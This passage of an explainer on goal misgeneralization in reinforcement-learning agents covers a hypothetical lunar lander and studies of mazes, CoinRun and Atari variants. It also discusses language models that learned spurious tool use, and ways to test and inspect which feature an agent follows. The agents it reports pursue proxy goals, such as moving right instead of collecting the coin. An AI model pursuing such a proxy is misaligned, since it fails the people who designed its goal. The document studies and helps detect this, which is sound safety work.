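For Barnett's lander, these results make it plausible that an agent would learn red paint from camera images. Colour is simple, and a painted pad covers more pixels than two small flags. Frequency would make no difference, since every training pad has both paint and flags. But the paint would lose much of its advantage if the rest of the moon were also reddish. In Brown and Young's mazes, black was also the colour of the walls, and it was the weakest feature of any training goal.

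### Predicting the goal from the training

Agents tend to learn simple, large and frequent features over others, but knowing this is not enough to predict what a particular agent will do. Brown and Young tried to predict the choices of 298 agents from their pipelines alone, meaning the sequence of one or two stages in which each agent had trained. The earlier scores, by contrast, came from each agent's own choices. The 298 included the 108 agents described earlier, and the others had also encountered a second object in training, which earned no reward.

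A method called latent policy gradients replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. It simulates gradient ascent on those ten numbers, stage by stage. Another 57 numbers, shared by all the agents, describe how strongly each feature drives learning and how much training on one feature affects the others.

The method follows the same rule as the two-input policy. If all values start at zero, a feature's influence after training depends mainly on its squared strength. Brown and Young's fitted squared strengths are about 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Shape should therefore have about twice as much influence as colour after training on a red cross, and colour should have slightly more influence than shape after training on a red diamond. The two agents described earlier behaved this way.

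When an agent clearly favoured one of two objects, the method picked the right one 87.7% of the time. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young considered only how often the agent reached each object and left out episodes in which it reached neither. They also measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better, and compared the full method with simpler versions:

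| Method of prediction | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The first column uses the same agents for fitting and testing, which could make the method look better than it is. But the mismatch rose only to 0.153 when Brown and Young tested it on pipelines they had left out of the fitting. The second column is a harder test, since the method was fitted without any two-stage training, and it still did far better than guessing. The method could still be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices bring the mismatch down to 0.092.

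Using only the last stage of training does much worse because agents keep part of what they learned earlier. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new one developed poorly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than one trained on the red cross alone.

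Suppose the designers first train the two-input policy on unpainted pads until the flag weight reaches 3, which makes the craft fly the right way about 95% of the time. They then paint every pad red and continue training until it is right 99% of the time. Red is still three times as strong as the flags, but there is little left to learn, so the red weight stays small. When the paint and flags disagree, the craft follows the flags about 85% of the time. If training had started from zero on painted pads and reached the same success rate, the craft would have followed the paint 97.5% of the time.

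Brown and Young found order effects, but they were small overall, and ignoring order made little difference to the fit across all agents. They used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They trained only one agent per pipeline, so they could not measure how much an agent's preferences would change with a different random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the change could be large for some pairs of objects. In those cases, one could not predict every agent's choice from its training without knowing the seed.

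## How the agent's own behaviour makes a feature look reliable

In Barnett's story, red paint accompanied reward because someone had painted the pads. People can also introduce such a correlation when training language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached a tag to every factual question in training, and their agents became more likely to search the web when the tag appeared on a maths problem. In the strongest case, they searched on about 40% of the problems in one maths test when the tag was present and about 1% when it was absent.

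An agent can also create a spurious correlation through its own behaviour, because it collects its own training data. As it settles into a routine, the data contain little else. Two things may then always occur together in the data even though they are unrelated elsewhere in the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. They imagine an office robot that fetches coffee by a short corridor and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy.

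### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues trained agents in a small maze to see whether this happens. The agent starts at the left, receives a green or purple signal, and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one. It also loses 0.1 points for each step, which favours short routes. The agent observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network also receives a record of past observations, so the signal remains available later.

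Early in training the agent wanders, so its location is a poor guide to which signal it received, and it needs to know both to choose the right goal. With practice it learns to move up at once and follow the upper path after a green signal, and to move down and follow the lower path after a purple one. Other routes are just as short, but these two never overlap. From the first step onwards, an agent on the upper path must have received green, so it can choose a goal by location alone without losing any return.

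For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one or the other way round. An agent that received the green signal is now on the purple route. If it relies only on location, it carries on to the purple goal and loses a point instead of gaining one. The rest of the maze is unchanged, and the agent could have crossed between the paths in the original maze too, but it had stopped doing so. Suau and colleagues therefore say that such an agent lacks out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to cope with unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment.

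They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and plotted the average return over 10 runs. The agents learned to solve the original maze. Their return on the icy maze also rose at first, but it fell with further training once they had committed to their two routes.

The researchers checked that the agents had stopped using the signal by giving the network the same record of observations twice, changing only the signal's colour, and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour had a large effect in the top right cell. The effect there was smaller by 30,000 steps, and by 100,000 the colour had no visible effect, so the agents had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then stopped. Over the same period, the colour's effect on the first move grew.

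### Enough information for the usual route

Suau and colleagues use "representation" to mean the part of the available information that the agent retains. A representation is Markov if, for any state and any action, it contains enough to predict the next reward and what the agent will retain at the next step. In the T-Maze, a Markov representation must include both the signal and the location.

A π-Markov representation, where π is the policy, only has to suffice for the states that the policy visits and the actions it takes there. For the practised agent, location is enough after the first move. If the policy is never to move, the representation needs no information, because the agent stays in the same place and always gets the same reward. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation contains only some of the variables that a minimal Markov representation needs, policy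 confounding is the reason.

A repetitive policy can also make an otherwise useless variable informative. If an agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, the elapsed time determines its location, so the agent can choose its moves based on time alone.

The formal definition of policy confounding depends on the difference between observing a feature and setting it. Observing means looking through the practised agent's record for every time it reached the green goal. The reward was always +1, because the agent only went there after a green signal. Setting means placing the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal. The reward is then +1 after a green signal and −1 after a purple one. A representation is confounded if observing and setting its variables lead to different predictions about the reward or the next step.

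An agent that chooses its own actions is always running experiments, but it can still make such mistakes because it does not control every feature that accompanies those actions. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, warns against assuming that such an agent is safe from them. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) similarly notes that even an agent that can intervene cannot fully remove confounding between different parts of its state.

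### A practised descent

The lander could develop the same kind of habit, although no one has trained an agent on the following example. Suppose the moon has two unpainted landing sites, one on the left and one on the right. On each flight, the flags stand at one of them, chosen at random. Landing between the flags earns 1, and landing at the other site earns 0.

At first the craft drifts about, and when it is low over the left site, the flags are there about half the time. With practice it learns to check the flags at the top of the screen, move to the correct side and come straight down. By this stage the flags are always there when it is low over the left site, so it can finish the descent using only its position. If a gust then blows it over to the right-hand site, it makes a good landing there, even though the flags are at the left site.

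Position predicts the flags only because of how the craft flies, so inspecting the training moons would not reveal this problem. The flags stand on each side equally often, and the ground has no other distinguishing mark.

Practice also reduces the evidence that could correct the habit. Suppose the craft ends up low over the wrong site on 10% of early flights. Ignoring the flags at that point would reduce reward by an average of 0.1 per flight. If better flying brings the 10% down to 0.5%, the average loss falls to 0.005, which could easily be too small for training to correct. The craft's growing skill therefore makes distinguishing situations rarer, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem fixes the share of distinguishing levels in training in advance.

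### Ground the craft never lands on

Habit can also preserve a preference for red paint. Suppose some training moons have two flagged pads, a red one and a blue one that is closer and would save fuel. An agent that always flies to the red pad gets a good return every time, but it never learns how much higher the return from the blue pad would be, because reward only provides evidence about the ground where the craft lands. If it tries the blue pad once in 10,000 flights, it gets very little of that evidence.

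People can get stuck in a similar way. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite long experience. One cause is the "hot stove effect", in which someone who wrongly believes that an option is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct the belief (Rich and Gureckis, 2015, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*).

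Trying other ground would not help on Barnett's training moons, because every flagged pad there is red. A craft that landed on unpainted ground would learn only that such ground earns no reward. Exploration can break a correlation that comes from the agent's habits, but this one comes from the environment, which has no blue pads.

An agent's own behaviour can also make colour look reliable. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) built a cross-shaped world in which the agent has to reach the centre. The agent trains on four versions, each with its own starting arm and background colour. If it always goes straight to the centre, it sees each colour in only one arm, so the colour perfectly predicts the best move. If it explored the other arms first, it would learn that the best move depends on its position and that the colour is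 irrelevant. PPO agents solved all four versions but failed on a white background, which they had not seen in training. Agents that also trained from the other arms could handle the new colour.

### Old data and random actions

Policy confounding is a particular risk for on-policy methods, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, classifies PPO as on-policy even though PPO makes several updates from each batch, because the policy changes only slightly during those updates. Off-policy methods can also learn from data that earlier or different policies collected. They often store this data in a replay buffer.

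Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, an off-policy method that learns to predict the return from each action. Besides the T-Maze they used two other small worlds:

- In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and take it to a door at the other end. In training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key.
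- In Diversion, the agent normally stays in the top row and can learn to ignore the part of its observation that shows which row it is in. In the test, an obstacle forces it into the bottom row.

In all three worlds, PPO's test return rose and then fell, while DQN still performed optimally in both training and testing long after it had settled on a policy.

The two algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that old data made the difference. A second experiment gives better evidence because it used only DQN, with a buffer of either 100,000 or 10,000 experiences. DQN's return on the icy maze declined with the smaller buffer. A buffer discards its oldest contents first, so a small one soon holds only data from recent, very similar policies.

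Random actions helped in some cases. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time instead of stopping all exploration. PPO also kept its performance when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same measures helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Too much randomness, however, changes the best policy itself. A lander whose engines often fire at random should probably keep away from rough ground, even if the shortest route passes over it.

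In Explore-Go, a method from Weltevrede and colleagues, each training episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from wherever it is, and training uses only this second part. On-policy methods can use Explore-Go too, because it changes only the starting point. With Explore-Go, DQN and PPO agents trained on 200 layouts of a four-room world did better on 200 other layouts. Making DQN explore more throughout training covered more of the world but gave worse test results than Explore-Go. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the worse results to less accurate predictions of return in the places it explored.

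Reinforcement learning can also narrow the behaviour of language models. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) cites several studies in which training made a model's reasoning less varied, even when its performance improved. Narrower behaviour makes policy confounding more likely, but these findings do not show that it has occurred.

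### Giving more weight to rare events

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that using the advantage, a standard part of many on-policy methods, can reduce policy confounding. These methods change the probability of each action the agent tried, and they weight each change. The weight can be the action value, which is the average return that follows the action in that state. It can also be the advantage, which is the action value minus the return predicted by a part of the agent called the critic. When the advantage is the weight, an action that does better than predicted becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely.

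Suppose the critic's representation includes the craft's position but leaves out the flags. Its prediction is then an average over every combination of state and action that shares this position. Let P be the probability of one such pair given the representation, Q its action value, and Q′ the average action value of the other pairs. Then:

prediction = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q′

Subtracting the prediction from Q gives:

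advantage = (1 − P) × (Q − Q′)

The advantage is therefore proportional to one minus the probability of the pair. In the two-site example, when the craft is low over the left site and continues its descent, the flags are below it 95% of the time. In the other 5%, a gust has blown it off course. We ignore all other actions to keep the sums simple.

| Flags | Probability | Action value | Advantage |
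|---|---|---|---|
| Below the craft | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05 |
| At the other site | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 × (0 − 1) = −0.95 |

If the weights are action values, the common case strongly reinforces the descent and the rare case has no effect. If they are advantages, the rare case is 19 times less frequent than the common one but has 19 times the weight, which makes up for its rarity.

Subtracting the prediction helps because training uses small batches; over unlimited data, the average update would be the same without it. If a batch has 32 samples of this descent, there is about a 19% chance that none of them involves a gust. Training on action values would then reinforce the descent with a weight of 1 in every sample, and none of the samples would show that the flags matter. With advantages the weight would be only 0.05, so such a batch would strengthen the habit much less.

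### The Key2Door tests

Suau worked out the same effect for Key2Door. In his version, the agent observes its location, numbered from 0 to 6, and whether it has the key. The reward for reaching the door is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent starts at location 2 in training and at location 6, next to the door, in the test. In the test it should go back for the key, but an agent that relies only on location will move right and reach the door without it.

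The table shows how often an agent at location 6 has the key, and the advantage of moving right from there if the representation contains only location. The action value is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Has the key at location 6 | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
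| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83.2% of the time when it reaches location 6. This may be why random actions did not help in the earlier Key2Door experiment.

Suau then trained PPO agents on either action values or advantages, with 10 runs of each. Both kinds did well from the usual starting point, but only those trained on advantages did well when they started beside the door. He found the same pattern in the T-Maze and Diversion, and similar results with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm.

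In the T-Maze, the agents trained on action values ended up ignoring the signal almost everywhere except at the start, while those trained on advantages used it throughout and kept taking several different routes. Training on advantages may therefore have helped partly by keeping behaviour varied, and these results don't separate that effect from the effect of giving rare events more weight. Suau's explanation is consistent with both, since large updates in favour of common actions also make an agent settle on one route sooner.

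### Why the earlier PPO agents failed

These results seem to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which PPO agents failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau suggests that normalisation caused the failures. Most versions of PPO adjust the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the scaling.

The table's last row shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every sample in a batch comes from an agent at location 6 with the key, and 90% of them move right. Normalisation changes the advantage of moving right from 0.006 to about 0.33, and that of moving left from −0.044 to about −3. The weight in favour of moving right is now about 55 times as large, although the batch contains no evidence about what happens without the key. If the batch did include samples without the key, normalisation would largely preserve their greater weight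 relative to the more common samples, so the harm probably comes mostly from batches that lack them.

Suau tested his explanation by training PPO with and without advantage normalisation. In Key2Door, the agents trained with normalisation failed the test and the others passed. His experiments also used a higher learning rate than the 2023 experiments, and a smaller step penalty in the T-Maze, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable. But he compared agents with and without normalisation within the new set-up, so the comparison is good evidence that normalisation matters.

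Larger batches may also help because they are more likely to include rare cases. They improved the test results of agents trained on action values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze. As a policy becomes more predictable, the batch needed to include a rare case can become impractically large.

Suau makes only modest claims for the advantage. The theorem assumes that action values come at least partly from returns the agent received. If a network had to estimate those values from the same incomplete representation, the formula would no longer hold as stated. All three worlds are also simple, and the researchers designed them to expose policy confounding. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

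The scaling also depends on some rare cases occurring. In the two-site example, an occasional gust would produce them, so training on advantages might keep the craft checking the flags.

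## Testing which feature the agent follows

A lander's training returns do not show whether it follows the paint or the flags, and its training history supports only a guess. A more direct test is to fly it with the paint and the flags in different places and record where the lander touches down.

Testers first list the features that accompanied reward in training. They then build situations in which following each feature would lead the agent to a different place, changing one thing at a time so they can tell what caused any change in behaviour. They decide before the first flight which outcomes to count. They also repeat the test on agents trained from other random seeds, since a single agent may be unusual.

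### Three features and four layouts

The moon has two landing sites. Suppose the designers forgot to move the pad between training flights, so it was always at the right-hand site. A trained agent might follow the red paint, the flags, or a habit of flying to the right. Testers can tell these apart by moving the paint and the flags independently, so that each is sometimes at the left-hand site without the other.

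| Layout | Red paint | Flags | Agent that follows paint | Agent that follows flags | Agent that follows position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| 4 | Left | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Each agent has its own pattern of landings over the four layouts, but no single layout is enough to identify the feature it follows. In layout 2, for example, a landing on the right could come from the flags or from habit, and layout 3 or 4 is needed to tell them apart. The full set can also reveal an agent that combines features. An agent that lands wherever at least two of the three features agree would land right, right, right and left, which matches none of the columns.

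### Counting the landings

Layout 2 has a red crater at the left site and a blue pad with flags at the right one. In an invented set of 200 flights, the craft lands in the crater 170 times, lands on the pad 14 times and crashes 16 times, so it follows the red paint in 85% of flights. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 90%.

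If the testers left out the crashes, the figure would be 170 out of 184, or 92%. Either calculation is reasonable, but they should choose one before they see the results. They should also decide in advance what else to exclude. For example, the 89% figure from Langosco and colleagues excludes mazes where the route to the yellow gem ran through the red line. This makes sense, because touching the line on the way is little evidence of which object the agent was heading for.

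The 170 landings don't prove that the craft was following the paint, because the painted site was also a crater. The testers could fly another 200 times with the crater unpainted and everything else the same. If the craft then almost never landed there, the paint must have mattered. If it still landed there about 170 times, it might be following the hollow shape of the ground or avoiding blue pads.

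The interval of 80% to 90% applies to further flights by the same agent. Suppose instead that the 200 flights came from 20 agents with ten flights each. Seventeen agents landed in the crater every time, and the other three produced all the pad landings and crashes. The total is still 170 crater landings, but the relevant result for predicting what a newly trained agent will do is 17 agents out of 20, and the interval widens to about 64% to 95%. This matters because retraining with only a different seed can change which object an agent chooses, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

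Brown and Young ran a much broader version of the test in mazes, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never marked a goal in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached one object first, reached the other first, or reached neither within 200 steps. Testing every pair also shows whether a fixed ranking of features could describe an agent's choices. No such ranking could describe an agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses.

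### Success by accident

In the invented result, the craft landed on the flagged pad 14 times. The flags may have influenced it slightly, but a craft that ignores them will also sometimes land on the pad by accident. The testers can measure how often this happens by removing the pad's flags and blue paint so that it looks like the surrounding ground, leaving the red crater in place, and counting how often the craft lands on the same spot.

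If the agent lands there in 10 of 200 flights, the 14 landings on the visible pad could easily be due to chance. If it lands there only once, something about the visible pad probably attracts it, though this comparison would not show whether that was the flags or the blue paint.

Without a baseline for how often an agent would reach the object by chance, testers may mistake luck for partial learning of the intended goal, or dismiss a small but real influence as luck. The baseline depends on the environment. In a narrow corridor, an agent can hardly avoid an object in its path, so even a high success rate may be little evidence that it learned the goal.

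### Moved coins, moved cheese and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known tests of this kind on trained agents. They used PPO and usually trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Three of the tests changed the position or number of objects.

| Game | Training | Change for the test | What the agent did | Inferred proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place that the agent can reach | It usually ignored the coin and ran to the end | Move right |
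| Maze | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | It went to the top right corner | Reach the corner |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | It often collected every key before opening the last chests | Collect keys |

The clearest result comes from CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin even though the coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any reward. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, which suggests that it had kept its skills.

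The proxy could still be something other than moving right. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall. Moving right and running to the wall produce the same behaviour until the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues later separated the two goals with a wall the agent could pass through. They also point out that other goals could explain what their agents did in these tests, and argue that finding one plausible proxy is enough to demonstrate goal misgeneralization.

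The invisible-coin baseline is an estimate of how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it and reach the end, based on how often such an agent would run into the coin by accident. The agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it and reached the end less often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on them. But an agent that dies on the way does not count as finishing, so extra deaths in the test levels could produce a similar difference.

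Langosco and colleagues also recorded how often agents died or got stuck, but they measured this in levels like those used in training, where the coin was typically at the end. The two rates come from different sets of levels, so adding them would not give the total failure rate for either set.

An experimenter can easily change more than one thing by mistake. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier post on the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) examined another team's CoinRun agent in levels with moved coins. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on that agent, commented that it had learned on the original version of the game, while the test levels came from a slightly different one. The coin's position was therefore not the only change in the images the agent saw.

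In the maze, the inferred proxy is a place rather than a direction. An agent cannot reach the corner just by moving up and right, because walls often force it to go another way first. One commenter on the 2021 post similarly said that heading for a corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right. The agents still learned to do it, and they kept using the corner as a guide even when the training mazes put the cheese at random within a small region around it.

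The result in Keys and Chests is harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A commenter suggested that it instead follows the rule of collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. Both rules fit an agent that gathers every key first, but its behavior after the last key can help distinguish them. Under the commenter's rule, it should go straight to the remaining chests. The researchers occasionally saw it spend the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the top right corner of the screen. That fits the first rule better, but because it happened only occasionally, it does not show how the agent usually behaves.

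Testers can also score each episode under both the intended goal and the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this on distinguishing levels, without using the proxy score in training. Agents that scored badly on the intended goal still scored well on the proxy, which suggests that they could pursue a goal in those levels. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy goal is hard to define, the researchers counted the keys an agent was carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the agent prioritized collecting them too much.

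### Atari games made easier

Langosco and colleagues modified a few games to separate specific features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a much wider range of changes. They used HackAtari, which alters Atari games by editing their memory while they run, since the source code is not public. The study covered 17 games and 32 variations, most of them meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

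In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could learn to play by watching the opponent. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This should make little difference to an agent that watches the ball.

The researchers tested several kinds of agent, all trained only on the original games. They also recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played a variation for 15. The final analysis included 128 people and 15 games. The table gives average scores for the human players, PPO and an algorithm called IMPALA before and after some of the changes.

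| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
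| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Since games use different scales, Blüml and colleagues measured the size of each drop relative to an agent that moves at random:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 with or without the change, so PPO's lead over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, or about 85%. IMPALA dropped by only about 10% and still won on average, so the changed game was not too hard for a trained agent. The human players improved by about 55%, although they still lost heavily.

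IMPALA lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games, and the other agents that learned from pixels did worse. People's scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, though by less than the agents' scores did.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Everyone played the original game first, so practice could account for part of their improvement. Many also started with low scores, which left them more room to improve than an agent near the maximum. Neither problem explains why an agent's score would collapse. More seriously, the researchers picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the figure of ten out of 15 does not estimate how often an arbitrary change would cause a large drop. Some of the other variations did no harm. For example, PPO scored 413 in Breakout when all the blocks were red, compared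 with 391 in the original.

### What a lower score leaves open

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their argument depends on the variations being simplifications, because a harder game could lower the score of an agent that had learned to play properly. They argue that if people find the changed game no harder and the agent still fails, it never learned the task as intended. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the tool, had also checked that agents could learn the modified games when trained on them.

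A game that is easier for people may still look unfamiliar to an agent. Stationary ice blocks are simple to jump across, but an agent trained on moving ones has never seen them. A large drop in the agent's score shows that its performance depended on something the change affected. Further tests may be needed to find out what that was, and the answer seems to differ from game to game.

Pong offers the best evidence for a shortcut, because the researchers altered only the opponent's movement and had a specific reason to expect it to matter. An earlier study they cite found that hiding the opponent also lowers agents' scores. But the agent may still be trying to return the ball, as its designers wanted, while using an unreliable way of locating it. It would then have learned a spurious correlation without acquiring a proxy goal. Recording the paddle's movements would give more direct evidence,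 because an agent that follows the opponent should tend to move its paddle according to where the opponent has stopped, even when the ball is elsewhere.

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, and regard this as a conflict with human goals. But the game also gives points for punching enemies, so an agent that learned to do this was following the reward, and removing the monkeys took away a source of points. The fault would then lie in the reward rather than in a spurious correlation. Still, PPO's score of 0 shows that it failed to earn points in other ways, such as collecting fruit or reaching the joey.

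The Breakout result may be due to a problem of perception. The PPO agents received greyscale images, so a red ball differed from the original only in brightness. A person could still see it easily, but the agents may have had trouble distinguishing it from the background. Consistent with this, agents given object positions instead of pixels were largely unaffected by colour changes, though they still did badly after many changes to how a game worked.

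Small differences between variations can change the result. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When all the cars stopped, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, while people's scores doubled from about 18 to 36. But PPO's score rose to 39 in another variation, "stop all cars edge", so the lack of movement alone does not explain the drop. Explaining the difference would require looking at where the cars stopped and what the chicken did in each variation.

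A low score also doesn't show whether the agent has lost its skill or is pursuing the wrong goal. The agent loses points both when it crashes and when it lands neatly in the wrong crater, but only the neat landing shows that it can still fly. A test therefore needs to record what the agent did and count these outcomes separately.

### Features nobody listed

The test can separate only the features that testers think to vary. The choice between a yellow gem and a red line separated colour from shape, but it could not show whether agents were using yellow or just the green channel of the image. The 2021 post describes an earlier version in which agents trained on a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. They almost always went to the star. That result also fits a preference for colour, but it doesn't distinguish yellow from the green channel either.

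Suppose again that every training pad for the lander was level and all other ground sloped. Testers who listed only paint, flags and position would probably keep their flagged pads level and their craters sloped. An agent that seeks level ground would then choose the flagged site in all four layouts and appear to follow the flags. The designers would not learn from these tests that it could later land on any level patch of unflagged ground.

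Finding a fault is much easier than ruling one out. A craft that repeatedly flies past a flagged pad to land in a red crater has a problem, even if the testers never learn whether it follows redness, brightness or something else. Landing on the flagged pad excludes only the rules that would have sent the craft elsewhere. Even with a complete list of features, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and testing each one with 200 flights would take more than 200,000 flights.

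One partial remedy is to randomly vary everything the simulator can change, including features nobody suspects. If a craft landed correctly on 200 such flights, its failure rate on that mix of situations would probably be below about 1.5%. But that bound applies only to the features the simulator varies, in the proportions the testers chose. A combination of features that occurred once in 1,000 flights would have about an 82% chance of never appearing in the 200.

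## Looking for the feature inside the network

When testers cannot build a situation that separates two features, they can look for evidence inside the network. This would be easy in the two-input policy, because testers could work out from the two weights how much the paint and the flags each contribute. A network with millions of parameters has no single weight for red paint, so researchers have to find out indirectly what its outputs depend on.

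### What raises the critic's estimate

In an agent trained with PPO, the critic is a natural place to start looking. It predicts future return, so if it has learned that coins bring reward, its estimate should rise when a coin is in view. Langosco and colleagues tested this on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

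They also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's estimate. The method computes a gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as that pixel's value changes. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and buzzsaws too. The sign of the gradient should show whether a pixel raises or lowers the estimate, but the signs were often hard to interpret. For example, a buzzsaw, which kills the agent, might appear to raise the estimate. The researchers therefore looked only at the size of the effect, and concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

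The lander's designers could run the same comparison on still images, without flying the craft. Some images would show ground painted red without flags, and others would show flags on unpainted ground. If the paint raised the critic's estimate and the flags did not, the critic would depend on the paint, though the policy might still depend on something else.

### Through the end wall

The CoinRun critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, where the coin had always been in training. To test whether the agent was heading for that spot, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the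 policy better than "reach the wall".

Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had never practised stopping at a wall or turning back. Even a policy that headed for walls might therefore have carried on through one. Either way, anyone who had used the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have been wrong.

The policy and the critic share most of their network but have separate outputs, trained for different purposes. The critic has to predict how much reward is coming and how soon, so the end wall is a useful sign that the coin is only a few steps away. The policy has to choose an action, and moving right is usually a good choice whether the wall is near or far. The critic guides the policy's training but never picks an action. The agent never got past the wall in training, so no update could have corrected what it did on the other side. This plausibly explains why the two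 learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues attribute it more generally to a difference in inductive bias.

Inferring an agent's goal from its critic is therefore risky. Even if the lander's critic gave high estimates over flagged ground and low ones over red craters, the policy could still fly to a crater. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned to predict return correctly everywhere. The critic is more useful for deciding what to test next. High estimates beside a wall, for instance, are a good reason to test what the policy does there.

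### What a highlighted region leaves open

Attribution maps are a kind of saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) argue that such maps suggest explanations without testing them. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, where it is unclear what observation could show the claim to be false.

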